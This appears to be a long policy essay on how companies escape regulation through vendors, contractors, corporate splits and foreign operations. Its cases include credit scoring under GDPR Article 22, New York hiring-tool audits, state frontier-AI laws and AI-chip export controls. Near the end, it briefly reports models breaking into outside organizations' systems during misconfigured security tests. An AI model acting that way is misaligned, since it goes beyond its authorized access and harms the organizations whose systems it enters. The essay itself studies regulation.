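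A lack of other income better explains how much harm a ban does. Ulyssea and Ponczek, in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade*, studied Brazilian regions after the country opened its markets to imports. Where enforcement was stricter, imports pushed fewer people into informal work, but more people lost their jobs. This hurt workers for whom an informal job would have been better than none. It is also a reason to arrange schooling or other work before a ban takes effect, as the Sialkot program tried to do.

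### Futile bans or incomplete coverage

People often conclude from leakage that bans are pointless. This is one of three standard objections to reform that the economist Albert Hirschman identified in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of reform since the French Revolution had argued that a reform would achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), change nothing (futility) or destroy some earlier gain (jeopardy).

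Leakage rates provide a test of two of these claims. A ban is futile if the rate is near 100 percent and perverse if it is well above 100 percent. Hirschman pointed out that the two arguments are hard to reconcile, because the perversity argument depends on society reacting strongly to a reform and the futility argument on society hardly reacting at all. He did not claim that such arguments were always wrong, but people make them against almost every reform, so their use against a particular ban is not evidence that it has failed.

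India's 1986 law is the strongest example of futility, since it did not measurably reduce child work in the banned trades and may even have increased it. But it failed mainly because officials barely enforced it, not because the work moved. Shipping is a better example of futility through leakage, since several countries relaxed their own crew rules to keep ships from leaving.

The shipping case also supports the other reading, that leakage shows where coverage is incomplete. Once European ports inspected ships of every flag to a common standard, owners could no longer avoid the rules by changing flags. Mexico is an even clearer example. In 2020, after years of failed reforms, further regulation of outsourcing could reasonably have seemed futile, but the 2021 ban ended most outsourcing at the factories that had used it. American states also licensed homework for decades with little success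 before the national codes moved most coat finishing into factories.

Incomplete coverage cannot fully explain these failures either. American law already barred every employer from having children clean slaughterhouse machines, but a contractor employed children to do it anyway. Blaming incomplete coverage can also become an excuse, because a reformer can point to one more gap after any failure. A fairer test is whether the practice declined once lawmakers closed the gap they had identified. It declined in Mexican factories and in the American men's clothing industry. It continued illegally in the artificial flower trade, and wage violations were still widespread in California's garment trade during the new law's first year.

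## Limits on AI decisions when a vendor or contractor does the deciding

A company that is barred from letting software make a certain decision can often buy that decision from another company, much as a slaughterhouse hires a contractor to do its cleaning. Legislators have begun to limit delegation to AI, and European courts have had to decide who is responsible when one firm runs the software and another acts on the result.

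### Why some researchers want limits

Most existing limits have ordinary aims, such as protecting people from errors and discrimination. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) offers a broader reason for limits. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without a sudden breakthrough in AI or a hostile system. Employers and governments have had to take some account of what people want because they depended on people's work and cooperation. That dependence weakens as AI takes over more of the work and the decisions.

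Competition makes it hard for any one organization to hold back from automating. Suppose two lenders each earn 10 while both employ loan officers. If only one replaces its loan officers with AI, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both do, they cut prices to compete and earn 8 each. Each lender earns more by automating whatever the other does, so both automate and earn 8 instead of 10.

A limit that bound both lenders would keep them at 10, but if one could escape it by buying decisions from a vendor, the other would soon have to do the same. The example explains why lenders would not stop by themselves, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop them, since borrowers might gain from the lower prices. To argue that someone should, Kulveit and colleagues rely on the combined effect of many such handovers across society.

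*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this kind of scenario for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass layoffs or a serious accident might instead provoke voters to stop the process early. Some political resistance already exists, but the laws it has produced are much narrower than the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it requires |
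|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's data law | No decision with serious effects by automated processing alone, with three exceptions |
| Human corroboration | California's SB 947, from 2027 | A person must confirm the evidence before a firing or discipline that relies mainly on a system |
| Judgment reserved for a profession | California's AB 1979 | Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment |
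| Independent audit | New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of hiring tools, with published results |
| Notice | Illinois, since January 2026 | Employers must disclose their use of AI in employment decisions |

PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that the California hospital rule lets AI advise in the exam room but not make decisions. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports a similar rule that keeps lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. The Illinois law also prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

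### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers any automated processing, from old statistical formulas to the newest AI. The EU Court of Justice first interpreted it in December 2023, in a case about a credit score, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

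SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. It holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

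In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU explained that treating only the lender's refusal as a decision could have left OQ, a loan applicant, without an explanation from either firm. SCHUFA, the credit agency that scored her, would not have owed her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might have owed her one but could not have given it, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If an employee of the lender had formally approved the refusal, each firm could have claimed that it had made no automated decision.

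The Court instead treated the score itself as the decision. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was fully automated. To find a significant effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting firms circumvent Article 22.

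An agency therefore may not produce such a score unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. Beatrice Webb had wanted to make the firm that gave out sewing responsible for conditions in the homeworker's room, whereas the Court extended responsibility from the lender to the agency that supplies the score.

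The SCHUFA case exposed a possible gap in Article 22's coverage, but it is not an example of leakage. Lenders were buying SCHUFA's scores long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so they did not start buying them to escape Article 22.

### Proving that the score decided

The judgment applies only if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, observed that the judgment closed the gap between the two firms but left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone can prove it. Suppose 100 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off. If the bank refuses 97 of them, the judgment clearly applies. If loan officers read the applicants' bank statements and lend to 30 of them, a court might decide otherwise. A refused applicant sees only her own refusal, so she cannot tell which kind of bank she dealt with.

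German courts disagreed about who must prove whether a firm relied on a SCHUFA credit score. In March 2025, a court in Bamberg inferred from SCHUFA's business and from banks' letters that the score was clearly a determining factor, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. A month later, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the judges presumed that a firm that pays for a score relies on it, unless someone proves otherwise. But in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei*, a Munich appeal court required the consumer to prove that the firm's decision rested decisively and exclusively on the score.

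The Munich standard would have made the 2023 judgment nearly useless to most people, because the evidence is in the lender's files. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) accused German courts of following a "principle of ineffectiveness", a play on the EU principle that national courts must make EU rights effective. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely agreed that courts had demanded too much proof. The court named six appeal courts that had set the standard too high and sent four cases back to Dresden, according to Rijo (2026) in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. It also held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data.

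### The electricity customer in Austria

In an Austrian case, two companies passed responsibility back and forth. A man ordered electricity online from Unsere Wasserkraft, a supplier owned by the province of Styria. The company welcomed him by email, then canceled a minute later because of his credit rating. The rating came from the credit agency KSV1870, which later corrected it.

According to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*, the credit agency KSV1870's terms said that its customers assessed creditworthiness themselves and had to cover the agency's losses if they broke data law. The electricity supplier pointed to KSV1870's score. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against both companies so that neither could refer the man to the other.

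noyb (2025) announced that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that KSV1870's score for a customer was an unlawful automated decision, and prohibited the agency from scoring him this way again without his consent. noyb expected an appeal. The order protected only this customer, but other people can make the same argument.

The authority was more lenient with the supplier, accepting that its automatic refusal was necessary for deciding whether to enter a contract and reprimanding it only for failing to explain what it had done. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, from datenschutz notizen, explains that KSV1870 could not use this exception because it had no contract with the man. By that logic, the supplier might have been allowed to calculate a similar score itself.

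The duty to explain had also become more precise. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month that a company must describe how it actually used a person's data. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling the person how different data would have changed the result, and adds that handing over the algorithm is not enough. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

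SCHUFA replaced about 250 data points with 12 published criteria in March 2026, and people can now recalculate their own scores. Since November 20, 2026, a new section of Germany's data protection act has allowed scoring, under certain conditions, as an exception to the Article 22 ban. The German data protection authorities stress in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026) that a company still needs a separate legal basis for using the data.

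In less than three years, the law on German credit scoring has gone from a disputed gap to a ban in principle and then to a regulated exception. Nobody seems to have measured whether lenders rely on scores less than before. People refused credit can now demand a better explanation, but humans may make no more of the decisions than they used to.

### New York's hiring tools

On paper, employers in New York City can't avoid the city's rules on hiring tools by using a vendor, because the employer is responsible for a tool even if another company built it. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for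 later ones.

Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override a human judgment. A company whose recruiters weigh the score equally with the résumé and the interview has no duty to audit the tool, and only the company knows how much weight its recruiters really give the score.

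In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5 percent, and notices from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may never have used a scoring tool, which makes them outsiders in Kanbur and Keen's terms. Others may have used a coverage gap, giving the score less weight so that the law did not apply. Still others may have relied on the score and said nothing, which is evasion. All three look the same on a company's website, a result the researchers called "null compliance".

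The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.6 also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply to it and leave the audit unpublished.

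Later official findings are less ambiguous. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found 17 cases of possible noncompliance, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

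Inspectors had the most trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An inspector who starts from published audits will mostly find the employers that comply, as British factory inspectors did when they worked from lists of outworkers. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspection could reduce evasion, but it cannot help when employers lawfully decide that the law does not cover them.

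### Reviewers who only sign

A company can also keep a person in the process who approves whatever the system recommends. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed how the report portrayed the system. The system compared tests with diagnoses and may not have used AI, but a doctor could approve an AI system's output just as quickly.

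Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer that had to pay for real reviews would have a strong reason to avoid them, and the signatures on file would look the same whether or not the reviews were real.

Under Article 22, a person's involvement in a decision must be meaningful, so a signature alone is not enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed, because the court was not convinced that Uber's staff had played more than a symbolic part. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects a later €825 million fine on Uber with automated decisions under the same article. A fine that large changes how the cost of token review compares with the cost of real review, but only if someone can find out what the reviewer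 did.

Even a sincere reviewer may provide little real oversight. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He warned that a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable.

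California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the result.

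The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result. This gives her something to challenge, which a job applicant in New York often lacks. But the employer itself judges whether it relied "primarily" on the system, so it could avoid these duties by describing the output as one factor among several. The law is not yet in force, so nobody can know how often employers will do this.

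### Staff who use unapproved tools

Employees can delegate decisions to AI without their employer knowing. A manager might paste two performance reviews into a public chatbot, ask which person to dismiss and write up the answer as her own. The company would record a human decision and might believe it had obeyed the law.

Surveys leave little doubt that employees use unapproved AI tools. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy. In a Microsoft survey of British employees published in October 2025, 71 percent said they had used consumer AI tools at work without approval. Both companies have an interest in the results, since KPMG advises firms on controlling AI and Microsoft sells approved tools. Employees may also underreport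 use that could get them into trouble.

These surveys mostly cover everyday work such as writing emails, not decisions about other people. Engadget, citing the trade site HR Dive, reports that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to lay off. Some of those managers may be using tools their employers bought. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* describes an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers said their company had at least one algorithmic management tool.

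Unapproved use is therefore common, and some managers use AI for serious decisions, but there is no good estimate of how often they use unapproved tools for those decisions. There also seems to be no documented case of a company encouraging unapproved tools to escape a legal limit, so that remains only a possibility. It would resemble the flower makers' use of parcel lockers, but there would be no physical goods in a subway station for an inspector to find.

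### Do the new employment laws reach contractors?

SB 947 (2026) applies whether an employer builds a system or buys one, so hiring a software vendor does not avoid it. But it protects only employees, which leaves out gig workers, who get jobs one at a time through an app. A broader bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered independent contractors too, and would have applied to hiring, promotion and most other decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed that bill, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

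This gap matters most for drivers and couriers, because apps already manage much of their work and California's Proposition 22 lets the companies treat most of them as contractors. SB 947 does not stop such a company from letting software close a driver's account. It is less clear how the law applies to agency workers. If a warehouse's system recommends sending one back to the staffing agency, the warehouse may argue that it has not fired anybody. A court might then have to decide whether the warehouse was a joint employer, as in the case against Hyundai. One National Law Review article gives the law's start date as January 1, 2027, and the other gives it as July 1.

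The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers the kind of workers California left out, those who work through digital platforms. The European Commission estimates that there are 43 million of them. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to close a worker's account, even if the worker is genuinely self-employed. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive applies wherever the platform is established and whether or not it uses an intermediary.

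Protection is weaker when a courier signs a contract with a small fleet company that supplies riders to an app. The directive's presumption of employment covers the courier's relationship with the platform. When an intermediary is involved, the directive requires equal treatment but lets each country choose how to ensure it, which may include making the platform and intermediary jointly liable. Poland's draft law of August 2026 goes further and applies the presumption to intermediaries too, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). If a country does only the minimum, platforms could still have a reason to move riders to contracts with fleet companies.

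The directive also does not bind private companies until each country writes it into national law, and most missed the deadline of December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The Commission can take late governments to court, where they may face fines. Until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin whose account an algorithm closes must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers in Amsterdam did.

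## Limits on AI developers when work moves to another company or country

California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models, rather than the employers and lenders that use them. The laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Because the heaviest duties apply only to developers above a certain size, a developer might try to avoid them by dividing its business. It might also pay another company to do the work, or do it in another country. No developer is known to have escaped a safety law in these ways, but companies have used similar methods to get around American controls on AI chips.

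### Who counts as a large developer

The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before the governor signed it, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or initiates its training, and it is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

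If each of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for training, performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them would need three months to carry out 10²⁶ operations. Only a few models exceed that threshold today, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

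Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that California uses the same two thresholds and also counts affiliates' revenue. Law firms disagree about New York's thresholds. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York also requires the computing to cost more than $100 million, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' thresholds as materially identical.

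The Illinois bill requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the bill sets civil penalties only for large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

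### What a split between companies would change

A London clothier could get below Britain's 1867 threshold of 50 workers by having some of the women he employed work from home, while still selling as many coats as before. A test based on revenue would still have counted those sales. Similarly, an AI developer does not get below the $500 million revenue threshold by giving some of its work to contractors.

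A developer also cannot lower its revenue total by splitting into companies under the same control, because the Illinois bill counts affiliates' revenue together. It defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediate companies. If a developer with revenue of $800 million split into two companies that earned $400 million each, and the same people controlled both, each company's total would still be $800 million.

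If the owners sell one of the companies to an unrelated buyer, both companies fall below the threshold. The company that trains the models is still a frontier developer, but it no longer needs an auditor or a published framework. Selling would be an expensive way to avoid a law whose largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Few Indian manufacturers stayed small to avoid the Factories Act, and a successful AI company would have even less reason to stay small.

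The bill also covers training that is split between companies. If one company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another uses as many again to develop it further, neither crosses the threshold alone. But the total for the finished model includes both the original training and later modifications, so it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. A company that hires a contractor to run the training is also covered, because it initiated the work. Beatrice Webb wanted a similar rule for wholesalers who gave out sewing.

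Opponents of the bill objected that this way of counting could cover small companies that only adapt somebody else's model. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes one opponent as saying that such companies "typically fall into that definition". If so, they would have only the lighter duties, but even those could burden a firm with ten employees. A rule that counted only the new computing would exempt these companies, but it would also make it easier to avoid the rule by dividing a training run.

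The revenue test has a larger gap that does not depend on a split. An independent laboratory that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on a model but earned only $50 million from customers would not be a large developer. A big technology company could pay to use the model, and the company's revenue would not count unless it controlled the laboratory. The bill does not define control, so a company with a 30 percent stake and a board seat might argue that it did not control the laboratory.

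Large developers must also file the names of their main owners with the state, which should help officials find hidden affiliates. But a company that thinks it is below the $500 million threshold files nothing, so officials would first have to suspect that it had left out an affiliate. New York City's inspectors similarly have to suspect an employer that has published no audit of its hiring tool.

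### Regulating the company instead of the model

Even with a good rule on affiliates, computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, and a model can also perform better by doing more computation when it answers a question. A dangerous model might therefore fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a harmless one might exceed it. Partly for this reason, California requires its technology department to reconsider the definitions every year.

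In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws cover certain companies rather than certain models. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would have to meet standards for security, testing and internal use in all its AI work. It could not avoid the standards by keeping one model just below a threshold, and regulators would have only a few companies to watch.

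Critics can object that the rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model. This is a serious problem where developers publish their models for anyone to download, because a small company can then start from a model that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule would also cover a large company that did AI research only on something like delivery routes. And because law and accounting determine the boundaries of a company, a developer might avoid the rule by having a partner own the data center and pay for the computing. Lawmakers could include what a partner spends on the developer's behalf, but they would again have to decide which companies to count as one.

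The state laws already combine the two approaches by using computing power to determine which companies they cover and revenue to determine which have the heavier duties. The California Assembly's analysis of the state's bill described it as "very light-touch". Because the duties are so light, none of these laws has yet put much pressure on a company to reorganize.

### Intermediaries in the chip trade

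American export controls have put much more pressure on companies. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to deny computing power to a rival, not to make developers more careful. Still, these controls provide the best-documented case of companies using intermediaries to get around a limit on AI.

In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) calls Hao Global a shell company. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*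 reports that Hsu used false shipping documents and sent the chips through other countries, and that prosecutors believe about $50 million worth reached China.

That is nearly a third of the total, but it is not a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The case also covers only smugglers who were caught.

An investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, has produced no such finding. The Commerce Department began it in 2024 because it suspected that chips were being diverted, and in June 2025 its agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Commerce on November 17, 2026, that it was leading a criminal investigation, but it announced no charges. Megaspeed denies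 wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*.

According to the same statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six investigations under the current administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. If the allegations are even roughly right, smuggling was a substantial business rather than the work of a few opportunists.

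### Companies that a listed company half owns

Companies could also get around the export controls without smuggling. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. For years, the restrictions did not automatically apply to a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless they were also on the list. A listed company could therefore do business through an unlisted subsidiary, unless another rule prohibited it.

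The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. In September 2025 its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds stakes together, so if two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of a third, the rule covers it. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* estimated that the rule would add thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of companies.

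Ownership is easier to check than control, because an exporter can often look up who holds a company's shares, while control may depend on private agreements. But a test based only on ownership misses a company that a listed firm runs with a 40 percent stake. The Illinois bill's test of common control would cover that company, though it would also lead to more disputes about what control means. American labor officials face the same difficulty when they try to prove that a client is a joint employer.

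The 50 percent rule was in force for only about six weeks. On November 10, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year as part of a trade agreement with China. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. The new date matches an extension of the trade agreement, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). As of December 2026, the government has a rule to close this gap but is keeping it suspended in exchange for other terms in the agreement.

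The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips than for other goods. A separate rule already requires a license to send those chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, whether or not the company is on the Entity List.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in another country. In 2023 the Bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But it had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers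 of AI chips as American controls on China tightened.

These imports are consistent with leakage but do not measure it. Some of the chips served customers who had nothing to do with China, and smugglers may have sent others on to China. Somewhat more direct evidence comes from reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. Senator Maria Cantwell cited these reports in a letter of November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

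The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

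"Large" means more than 12 million units of the performance score that the export rules use. By Nvidia's published specifications, about 760 H100 chips reach that threshold, and they would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The rule should therefore stop a company from openly renting enough computing power at one data center to train a frontier model, even if it leaves room for smaller projects.

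The Bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule had banned these rentals all along. If a court agrees, companies that believed they were using a coverage gap were breaking the law. Such a ruling could deter others from relying on doubtful gaps, though it would be hard on a data center operator that had followed the government's published advice.

The tests that these laws use to decide which companies they cover each miss something different.

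| Rule | What it looks at | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Factory Acts Extension Act, 1867 | People working on the premises | Workers sent home with their work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue of the developer and companies under common control | An independent laboratory with rich investors and few sales |
| 50 percent rule (suspended) | Shares that listed companies own | Control through a smaller stake |
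| Chip and remote-access rules | Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent | An unrelated intermediary that conceals the real customer |

### Foreign developers with European users

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to a company anywhere in the world that sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems when the output is used in the EU. According to the preamble, this second rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the Act by contracting work out to another country.

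A bank in Paris, for example, might send loan applications to a company in India that scores them with an AI system. The Indian company has sold no software in Europe, but the Act covers it because the bank uses its scores there. The bank also has its own duties, so the applicant would not face two companies that each denied having made an automated decision, as the woman in the SCHUFA case did. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, do not apply yet, so nobody can know how well this will work.

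Crowell & Moring's lawyers read all three American state laws as also covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever it is based. On that reading, a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still be subject to California's law unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

Like port inspection of foreign ships, these laws depend on access to customers rather than on where a company is registered. But a port inspector can board the ship and look at the crew's quarters, while the computers that produced a credit score stay abroad. European officials can ask for documents, fine the provider or order its product off the market. These powers should work on a company that earns a lot in Europe, but they would do little against one with no European business to lose, just as port inspection does little against tankers whose customers do not care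 about the ships' papers.

The provision on output also applies only to AI systems in use, not to the training of general-purpose models. A developer that trained a model abroad and kept it for its own research, with no product or output going to Europe, would be outside the Act. The American remote-access rule tries to deal with countries that could host such work by pressuring their governments. The Commerce Department has warned that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips, a threat that resembles the blacklisting of lax flag states.

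### Has any developer moved to avoid a safety rule?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer moving its training or research to another company or country to avoid a safety rule. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models abroad to use chips they could not buy, rather than to escape a duty to test or report.

Withholding a product from a market is different from moving the work behind it. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection. European customers could not use the model, but Meta continued developing it in the United States as before.

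The absence of documented moves is weak evidence that developers would stay put under stricter laws. The safety laws are new, and publishing a framework costs far less than relocating hundreds of engineers. A ban on training models above a certain size would give developers a stronger reason to move, but no large developer has faced one. Some moves would also be hard to detect, since companies don't have to disclose which data centers they use for which experiments.

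Contracted safety testing has caused confusion about who is responsible for mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests. The security firm Irregular helped run evaluations of this kind, which left room for dispute over which company should have caught the mistake. There is no evidence that Anthropic hired a contractor to get around a rule. The Illinois bill would require the developer to report a critical safety incident involving its model no matter who was running the test.

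### Where the comparison with labor breaks down

Training a frontier model is harder to hide than sewing. An employer could have trousers sewn in a hundred bedrooms, but a site with 32,000 H100 chips draws roughly 45 megawatts, including cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Few companies can build such a site, and one company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips. An inspector looking for the largest training sites would need a much shorter list than New York needed for its homeworkers in 1927.

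However, inspectors cannot tell from the building who is renting a data center. A customer can end a contract in Malaysia and begin another in Brazil without moving any machines, much as a shipowner can change a tanker's flag without moving the ship. Inspecting data centers would therefore help enforce a limit on training only if operators also had to record who their customers were and what those customers were computing.

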